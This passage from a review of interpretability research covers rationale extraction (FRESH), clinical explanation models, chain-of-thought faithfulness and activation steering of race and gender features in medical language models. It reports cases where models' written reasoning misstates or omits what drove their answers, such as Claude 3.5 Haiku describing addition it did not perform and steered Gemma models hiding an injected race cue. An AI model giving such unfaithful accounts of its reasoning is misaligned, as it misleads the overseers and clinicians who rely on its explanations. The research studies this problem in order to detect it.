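Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend this to pretraining. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that learns by filling in masked text. The share of masked tokens varies from none to all during training, so the model learns to treat a masked position as holding no information. Madsen and colleagues can then measure leave-one-out importance by masking a word instead of deleting it, which gives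 the model a kind of input it saw in training. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The approach avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs for models trained this way, but not for the many language models that learn only to predict the next token. It also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, as in the note that mentions metformin twice.

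Researchers continue to use ERASER's measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) formalizes comprehensiveness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) computes both measures by masking the one to five highest-ranked tokens in short texts. But faithfulness measures can disagree. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, notes that explanations that do best when judged by the share of words one must remove to flip the label may have the worst sufficiency. The survey also considers these metrics unsuitable for free-text explanations.

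### A classifier that receives only the snippet

Instead of testing a rationale afterwards, one can build a model that has nothing else to go on. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola did this in 2016 with one network that picks words and another that classifies them. Training the two together is difficult because picking a word is a yes-or-no choice, so there is no smooth way to adjust it, and results varied widely between runs. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, separated the training into steps. Wallace and Wiegreffe were also on the team, a year after their papers had taken opposite sides on attention. Their method, FRESH, works as follows:

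1. Train an ordinary model on the full texts and their labels.
2. Score every word by its importance to that model, using attention weights or gradients.
3. Keep a fixed share of each text, either the highest-scoring words or the unbroken passage with the highest total score.
4. Train a new classifier that receives only these snippets (and the question, if the task has one).

The scores in step 2 do not have to be faithful, because they only help choose the snippet. The snippet serves as the explanation for the new classifier, which never receives the rest of the text. FRESH can therefore use attention weights even if they explain nothing about the model that produced them.

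FRESH guarantees that two texts with the same snippet get the same label, whatever else they contain. This guarantee applies to the new classifier and doesn't explain why the original model made its predictions. Words outside the snippet can still influence the label, because changing one of them can change which snippet the system selects. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to explain why FRESH chose a snippet, and that they don't clearly understand how the classifier uses it.

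They used BERT, a pretrained language model, in every system they tested, including their versions of the model by Lei and colleagues and the later model by Bastings, Aziz and Titov. The table gives the F1 score of each system's best variant.

| | SST | AG News | Evidence Inference (abstracts) | Movie reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text kept | 20% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
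| Full-text model | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| FRESH | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Lei and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Bastings and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.50 | – | 0.44 |

FRESH came close to the full-text model on long documents and fell furthest behind it on SST, where a fifth of an average sentence is only three or four words. Much of its advantage over the 2016 design is that its scores vary less between runs. On SST, the 2016 design scored between 0.47 and 0.84 over five runs, while the best FRESH variant stayed between 0.80 and 0.82.

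Jain and colleagues also asked crowd workers to guess the label from snippets of 100 movie reviews and 100 MultiRC passages. For the reviews, workers were right 92% of the time with unbroken FRESH passages, 88% with the 2016 design and 99% with human rationales. But they were also right 84% of the time with random passages of the same length. On MultiRC, they were right 69% of the time with FRESH passages and 65% with random ones, which is little evidence that FRESH picked out what a person would need to answer the question. The workers found unbroken passages easier to read than scattered words.

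### The choice of snippet can carry the answer

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that a snippet can satisfy the guarantee and still mislead users. In an extreme case, the extractor could predict the label itself and encode it by position, selecting words near the start of a positive review and near the end of a negative one. The classifier would then need only the position, but the user would assume it had relied on the words.

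To see whether such signals exist, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict a model's decision from the pattern of selected positions, without any of the words. On patterns from FRESH, its accuracy was 35% for AG News (chance is 25%), 39% for Evidence Inference (chance is 33%) and only 52% for SST (chance is 50%). It was usually more accurate on patterns from the 2016 design. On IMDb reviews, for example, it reached 69%, compared with 54% for FRESH. This is probably because the 2016 design trains its two networks together and so rewards any signal that helps the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that their test shows only that nothing in the design prevents the classifiers from using these signals, not that they do use them.

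In their other scenario, which involves no hidden code, an invented review says that a viewer enjoyed a film about the history of Iran but was "disappointed" that it was so short. The extractor predicts from the word "Iran" that the review is negative, and passes on only "disappointed", which people would accept as a reason. The classifier does rely on "disappointed", but the system would have given the review a different label if the film had been about Hawaii. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the rationale to challenge a decision. FRESH is vulnerable to this problem because the model that scores the words has already learned to predict the label.

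Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that a model first predicts from the full text and the system then looks for a snippet on which the same model gives the same answer. The snippet is evidence for a decision already made, so it can't have caused that decision. This gives up FRESH's guarantee that the classifier received only the snippet. It also requires a model that can handle fragments, so they add randomly highlighted texts to its training, much as Hase and colleagues do. Extract-then-predict models remain in use, and *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still says the design guarantees that the selected words are the ones used for the prediction. This is true of the classifier, but the objection is about the whole system.

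### Readable evidence from clinical notes

Wallace and his colleagues have used a similar division of labor for hospital records, with a language model to produce the evidence and a much simpler model to combine it. McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, had experts write yes/no questions such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" The language model Flan-T5 answers each question about a patient's notes, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature $f_n$ in a logistic regression:

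$$p(y = 1) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_n w_n f_n\Big)$$

Each answer contributes exactly $w_n f_n$ to the total, so a doctor can see what raised or lowered the prediction. On three hospital prediction tasks and on classifying chest X-ray reports, the method did worse than both BERT and a regression on 30,000 words, but better than a regression limited to 100 words.

The weights also showed that, in the X-ray data, a sign of air around the lung (pneumothorax) lowered the predicted probability that the report was labeled with a partial lung collapse, even though pneumothorax can cause one. The team suspects that radiologists who find a pneumothorax, which is an emergency, often don't also report the collapse.

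The arithmetic is transparent, but its inputs are answers from an opaque model. McInerney and colleagues point out that nobody can easily verify that Flan-T5 is answering the question the expert had in mind. Some questions also explain little. For example, when the task is to predict death, asking whether the patient is at risk of death only restates the task.

In a later system, the language model writes short pieces of evidence instead of answering yes or no. McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, used it to estimate the risk of cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) in intensive-care patients. A version of BERT turns each piece of evidence $e_j$ into a vector $f(e_j)$ separately, and the model averages their effects:

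$$p(\text{diagnosis } i) = \sigma\Big(b_i + \frac{1}{E} \sum_{j=1}^{E} w_i \cdot f(e_j)\Big)$$

The starting point $b_i$ reflects how common the diagnosis is. Because the pieces don't interact, the system can show the risk each would imply on its own. These individual risks overstate each piece's effect on the final prediction, which divides each contribution by $E$, the number of pieces. The team told the clinicians testing the system to focus more on whether a piece raised or lowered the risk than on by how much.

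Four clinicians reviewed 24 cases and rated 38% of the evidence useful or very useful, compared with 24% when the language model's own confidence determined the order and 26% when the system used raw sentences from the record. Each percentage is based on only about 55 pieces of evidence. The clinicians changed a risk estimate seven times after reading the evidence, and two of those changes were toward a diagnosis that later appeared in the record.

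A clinician also checked the 42 pieces that reworded the notes and found that five were at least partly made up. Reviewers had rated three of these five useful. In one case the system reported a bleeding lesion in the colon, but the note said the patient no longer had one. The explanation can still be faithful here, because the prediction did depend on the system's sentence, even though that sentence contradicts the note.

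### Influential training examples

Rationales identify words in the input, but the reason a model relies on those words lies in its training data. Instance attribution looks for the training examples that most influenced a prediction. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) compares influence functions, which estimate this effect but take a lot of computation even to approximate, with methods that need less, such as measuring how similar a training text is to the test text. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Wallace co-wrote, also highlights the words that made each training example influential. The team used this to look for artifacts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not in the task itself. They found that real models use the shortcut from the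 invented movie review: when they inverted the numerical ratings in 100 IMDb reviews, 34% of the predictions flipped. The best combined method put a rating among its top five words for 99% of these reviews, compared with 78% for the best method that looked only at the input, though the figure for other combinations was as low as 48%. In a small study, nine graduate students searched for artifacts that the team had planted. They identified 47% with a combined method, 32% with highlighted inputs and 4% with influential examples alone. The approach needs test examples in which the artifact appears, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues call its biggest limitation.

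## Explaining large language models through their written reasoning and hidden states

Language models can also write explanations of their answers. Unlike a rationale, such an explanation isn't part of the input, so researchers can't test it by deleting it. The best-known kind is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. It often makes answers more accurate, and it reads like an account of how the model reached them, but researchers need different experiments to test whether that account is faithful.

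### Training small models on a larger model's reasoning

Chains of thought are also useful as training data. In distillation, researchers train a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", and students usually do better if they learn to produce the teacher's reasoning along with the label. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tried to find out why. Their teacher was Mistral-7B-Instruct, and their students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. They used three sets of multiple-choice questions on common sense or elementary science, such as whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster. For each training question, they gave the teacher the correct answer and had it write a justification, which averaged 36 tokens.

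All three student models did better on all three datasets when the training text put the reasoning after the label instead of before it. If students benefit from reasoning their way to an answer, the reasoning should help most when it comes first. A student trained with the label first can give its answer and stop without writing out the reasoning. The table shows GPT-2's accuracy in percent.

| Training text | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | QuaRel |
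|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 63.1 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| Reasoning, then label | 67.2 | 69.7 | 66.3 |
| Shuffled reasoning, then label | 34.6 | 41.6 | 32.9 |
| Label, then reasoning | 70.9 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Label, then shuffled reasoning | 69.6 | 70.2 | 70.6 |
| Label, then 15 key tokens | 71.3 | 74.9 | 71.3 |
| Label, then 15 words similar to it | 63.8 | 60.0 | 59.9 |

When the reasoning came after the label, its word order hardly mattered, and 15 tokens worked about as well as the full text. Wadhwa and colleagues picked these tokens with a gradient measure of how much each one affected the answer. In the baseball example, the tokens included "strength", "throw" and "faster". Words that crowd workers picked out of the QuaRel justifications helped less (67.1%), and words that only resembled the label didn't help. The student seems to benefit from seeing the particular words that connect a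 question to its answer, though Wadhwa and colleagues say they have not fully worked out the mechanism.

Shuffling the reasoning sharply reduced accuracy when it came before the label. GPT-2 scored 32.9% on QuaRel, where guessing between the two options would get 50%, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer at all. The student models had a similar problem when Wadhwa and colleagues masked most of the reasoning, often producing mask symbols until they reached the length limit.

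These experiments don't directly measure faithfulness, because they score the student's accuracy and not whether its reasoning matches how it reached its answer. The teacher already had the answer when it wrote each justification, so the text doesn't record how it would have found the answer itself. A student that gives its label first can't have used reasoning that it writes afterwards. The results therefore show that a model can improve after training on reasoning without following that reasoning when it answers. However, the students were small, and larger models that write long reasoning before they answer may depend on it much more.

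### Whether written reasoning explains the answer

Two 2026 papers co-authored by Noah Siegel reach conclusions that sound opposed. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an explanation without further checks. They consider a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound and matter to the answer, the answer depends on the reasoning, and the text includes every important cause.

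Barez and colleagues then collect cases from earlier research that break these conditions. When researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up the approximate sum of two such numbers, but when asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the digits and carried the one. Other models made an error in one step and used the correct number later without mentioning the correction. These models are no longer current, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that tests with planted hints can make the problem look worse than it is.

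Barez and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. In 21.7% of the papers, the main method or a safety claim relied on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers. Barez and colleagues still support using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but want anyone who calls them an explanation to test and report their faithfulness.

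Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that tests built on trick prompts and reasoning errors become less informative as models stop making those mistakes. They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short profile, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model then predicts the first model's decision about a similar patient whose profile differs in one or two features. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. If $A$ is the share of correct predictions, the score is

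$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, it has removed a quarter of the errors, and the score is 25%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, three of them medical. The scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped the predictor more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This comparison matters because an explanation might help just by reminding the predictor of general medical knowledge.

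Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders.

The papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Explanations can be informative on average yet unsafe to rely on in a particular case, and even with the best ones, about two-thirds of the prediction errors remained. Prediction tests can also show that an explanation gives the right criteria, but not that it describes the right steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the one would help someone predict its answers to other sums, because the method it describes gives the same result as the one it uses. The heart-disease profile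 Mayne and colleagues print has only nine features, whereas a discharge summary leaves far more room for omissions.

Explanations may become more faithful if developers train models for it. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted random words or a user's opinion into questions and checked whether the model's answer changed. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the answer and for leaving it out if it hadn't. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it rose from near zero to as high as 0.66, and to 0.69 on types of question that were not in the training data. Training on one kind of insertion helped little with the other, and only Llama showed some transfer, from random words to user opinions.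 A trained model may therefore still leave out influences that its developers didn't think to insert.

### Describing activations in words

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, instead of what it writes. People can't interpret these numbers by reading them, so some researchers use a second language model, called the verbalizer, to put them into words. Patchscopes takes the activation at one token in the model being studied and inserts it into the verbalizer as it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) instead trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations, and gives it the activations of every token at one layer.

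Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, including Wallace, point out in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) that a correct description could come from something the target model learned in training, which its activations may contain. It could also come from the text the target was processing, which the activations carry too but the researcher already has. Or it could come from the verbalizer, which is a language model with knowledge of its own. Li and colleagues call information privileged if one can get it only by looking inside the target model.

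Their first control left out the activations. On a benchmark from earlier work, the verbalizer has to supply facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer, LIT averaged 0.64 over six kinds of fact and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. The same Llama model, given only the original text and the question, also averaged 0.64. With Ministral 8B, the text-only control scored 0.68, higher than LIT (0.61) or Patchscopes (0.27). A high score on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that a method reveals anything about the target.

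Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations at layer 15. When they gave Llama this imperfect reconstruction and the question, it again averaged 0.64. So even a verbalizer that uses the activations could succeed by recovering the prompt from them and answering from its own knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, they invented people, each with a home country and a favorite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They trained the target, but not the verbalizer, on biographies of these people. In one version, the attributes fit stereotypes about the person's name, and LIT got the country right 72% of the time. In another, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original stereotypes better than the shuffled facts the target had learned. In a third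 version, with made-up names and attributes, LIT and Patchscopes got nothing right.

The zeros are hard to interpret because the target model's activations at the layers tested may not have contained the made-up facts in a readable form, even though the model had learned them. In a larger version of the test with at most ten answers per attribute, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time, not far above guessing.

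The reverse experiment is more convincing. Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on the made-up people and tested it on a target model that had not been trained on them. A faithful description of the target should have scored zero, but LIT scored between 12% and 45% and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Lucky guesses from the short list of answers probably explain part of this, but those guesses also come from the verbalizer, not the target.

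Li and colleagues tested only models with about 8 billion parameters, mostly on question answering. They still consider verbalization promising and suggest testing it on cases where the target and the verbalizer give different answers to the same input. If the target's activations change the verbalizer's answer, that would be some evidence that the verbalizer is describing the target.

### Changing a patient's gender or race inside a model

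Researchers can also change activations and see what happens to the output, as Feucht and colleagues did with attention heads. Wallace and colleagues used this approach in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma et al., 2025) to find where OLMo-7B-Instruct represents a patient's gender and race. When they asked the model to describe a typical patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 98% of the patients it made up were women, compared with about 64% of patients in American studies.

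The team ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model and copied the activation at "Male" from one of its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They inserted it at the last token of the disease's name in the original prompt. At layer 18, a plain copy had little effect, but doubling it made every patient male. The text stayed fluent, and in a multiple sclerosis example the medical history hardly changed. An activation from the words "prostate cancer" also worked, and it changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers, which suggests the model uses much the same representation of gender outside medicine.

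Race was harder to change than gender. Both early and middle layers affected it, and altering one layer had less effect. Altering several neighboring layers together worked better, so information about race is probably more spread out.

Ahsan and colleagues then tried two clinical tasks. In the first, they took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the words that revealed gender and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. Yes answers were 3.5 percentage points more common when they inserted a female activation than when they inserted a male one. With the original summaries, yes answers were 8.25 points more common with a Black activation than with a white one, though this gap varied a lot between prompts (±5.8). Stating the patient's race in the prompt gave a smaller gap of 4.3 points. In the second task, the model ranked possible diagnoses for a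 case. The average rank of the correct diagnosis differed by 0.24 between male and female patients and by 0.08 between Black and white patients. Both differences were statistically significant, but each came from a single case.

These interventions can reveal a bias that a model's written answer doesn't mention, but that doesn't show a hospital could use them to correct it. In the abstract for *What (if anything) can interpretability do for healthcare?*, a 2025 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, Wallace wrote that it is unclear how far such methods "might offer actionable insights in realistic, domain-specific tasks."

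### Finding racial bias with sparse autoencoders

Later that year, in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tested a method that doesn't require researchers to know in advance what they are looking for. The method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People may be able to name these features. Ahsan and Wallace used existing autoencoders with about 16,000 features for the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funded the study.

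The features' existing labels were often wrong for medical text. One feature labeled as references to vehicle maintenance and repairs responded to heart valve replacements. So Ahsan and Wallace had another language model write new descriptions based on hospital notes.

To find features related to race, they trained a classifier to predict from the features whether a discharge summary was about a Black or a white patient. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African American". It also responded to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

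They then tested whether this feature affects what the model writes. If $z_r$ is the feature's value and $z_{\max}$ is the largest value of any feature at that point, they set

$$z'_r = z_r + \alpha z_{\max}$$

and converted the altered features back into activations. The factor $\alpha$ controls the strength of the change. They gave the models 500 hospital summaries and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Raising the feature increased the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising a feature for white patients changed it by -1 and 9 points.

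The size of these effects warrants some caution, because Ahsan and Wallace chose $\alpha$ partly to produce many "yes" answers without garbling the text. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration, so raising it may suggest violence as well as race. Ahsan and Wallace were worried about that association, but the overlap makes it hard to tell how much of the effect comes from race alone.

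The prompt also asked the models to state the patient's race and explain their answer. After the change, the smaller model always stated that the patient was Black, and the larger one did so 78% of the time. Neither model's reasoning mentioned race as a factor. In one case, the smaller model changed its answer from no to yes and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and medication. Ahsan and Wallace conclude that chains of thought "should not be trusted in such settings."

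This is strong evidence that an explanation can omit a cause, since the researchers introduced the cause themselves, but weaker evidence of how often this happens when nobody has altered the activations. In Mayne and colleagues' income-prediction task, explanations were no more likely to be highly misleading when the two cases differed in race or sex than when they didn't.

Ahsan and Wallace also tried to reduce bias by setting the feature to zero. This worked well when the models made up patients with a given condition. The share of Black patients fell from 88% to 46% for cocaine abuse, from 85% to 52% for high blood pressure in pregnancy, and from 99% to 73% for uterine fibroids. Each drop was larger than when they instead told the model to avoid stereotypes, which lowered the share for cocaine abuse to 64%.

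For more realistic tasks, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models hospital summaries and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions. They also used Q-Pain, a set of cases in which every patient should receive pain medication. Each case appeared once with a Black patient and once with a white one. They measured a model's preference for "yes" over "no" as the difference between its raw scores for the two words. The racial gap in the table is this difference for Black patients minus that for white patients. The last column shows how much the model's preference changed when they set all the race-related features they had found to zero, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger.

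| Task | Gemma 2 model | Racial gap before | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 0.18 | 1.1% |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 9B | -0.20 | 0.3% |

Both models treated Black and white patients differently on every task, though on pain medication the smaller one favored Black patients. Removing the features narrowed the gap only for fibroids (by 0.05) and high blood pressure (by 0.03). Removing them from five layers at once worked no better. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tests, but on cocaine abuse it overcorrected and made the model more likely to answer "yes" for white patients.

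Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in long notes the model mixes race with clinical concepts across many features. If so, removing those features could remove medical information the model needs. Leaving them in would require checking whether each apparently clinical feature is a proxy for race, which is the kind of question the autoencoder was supposed to resolve.
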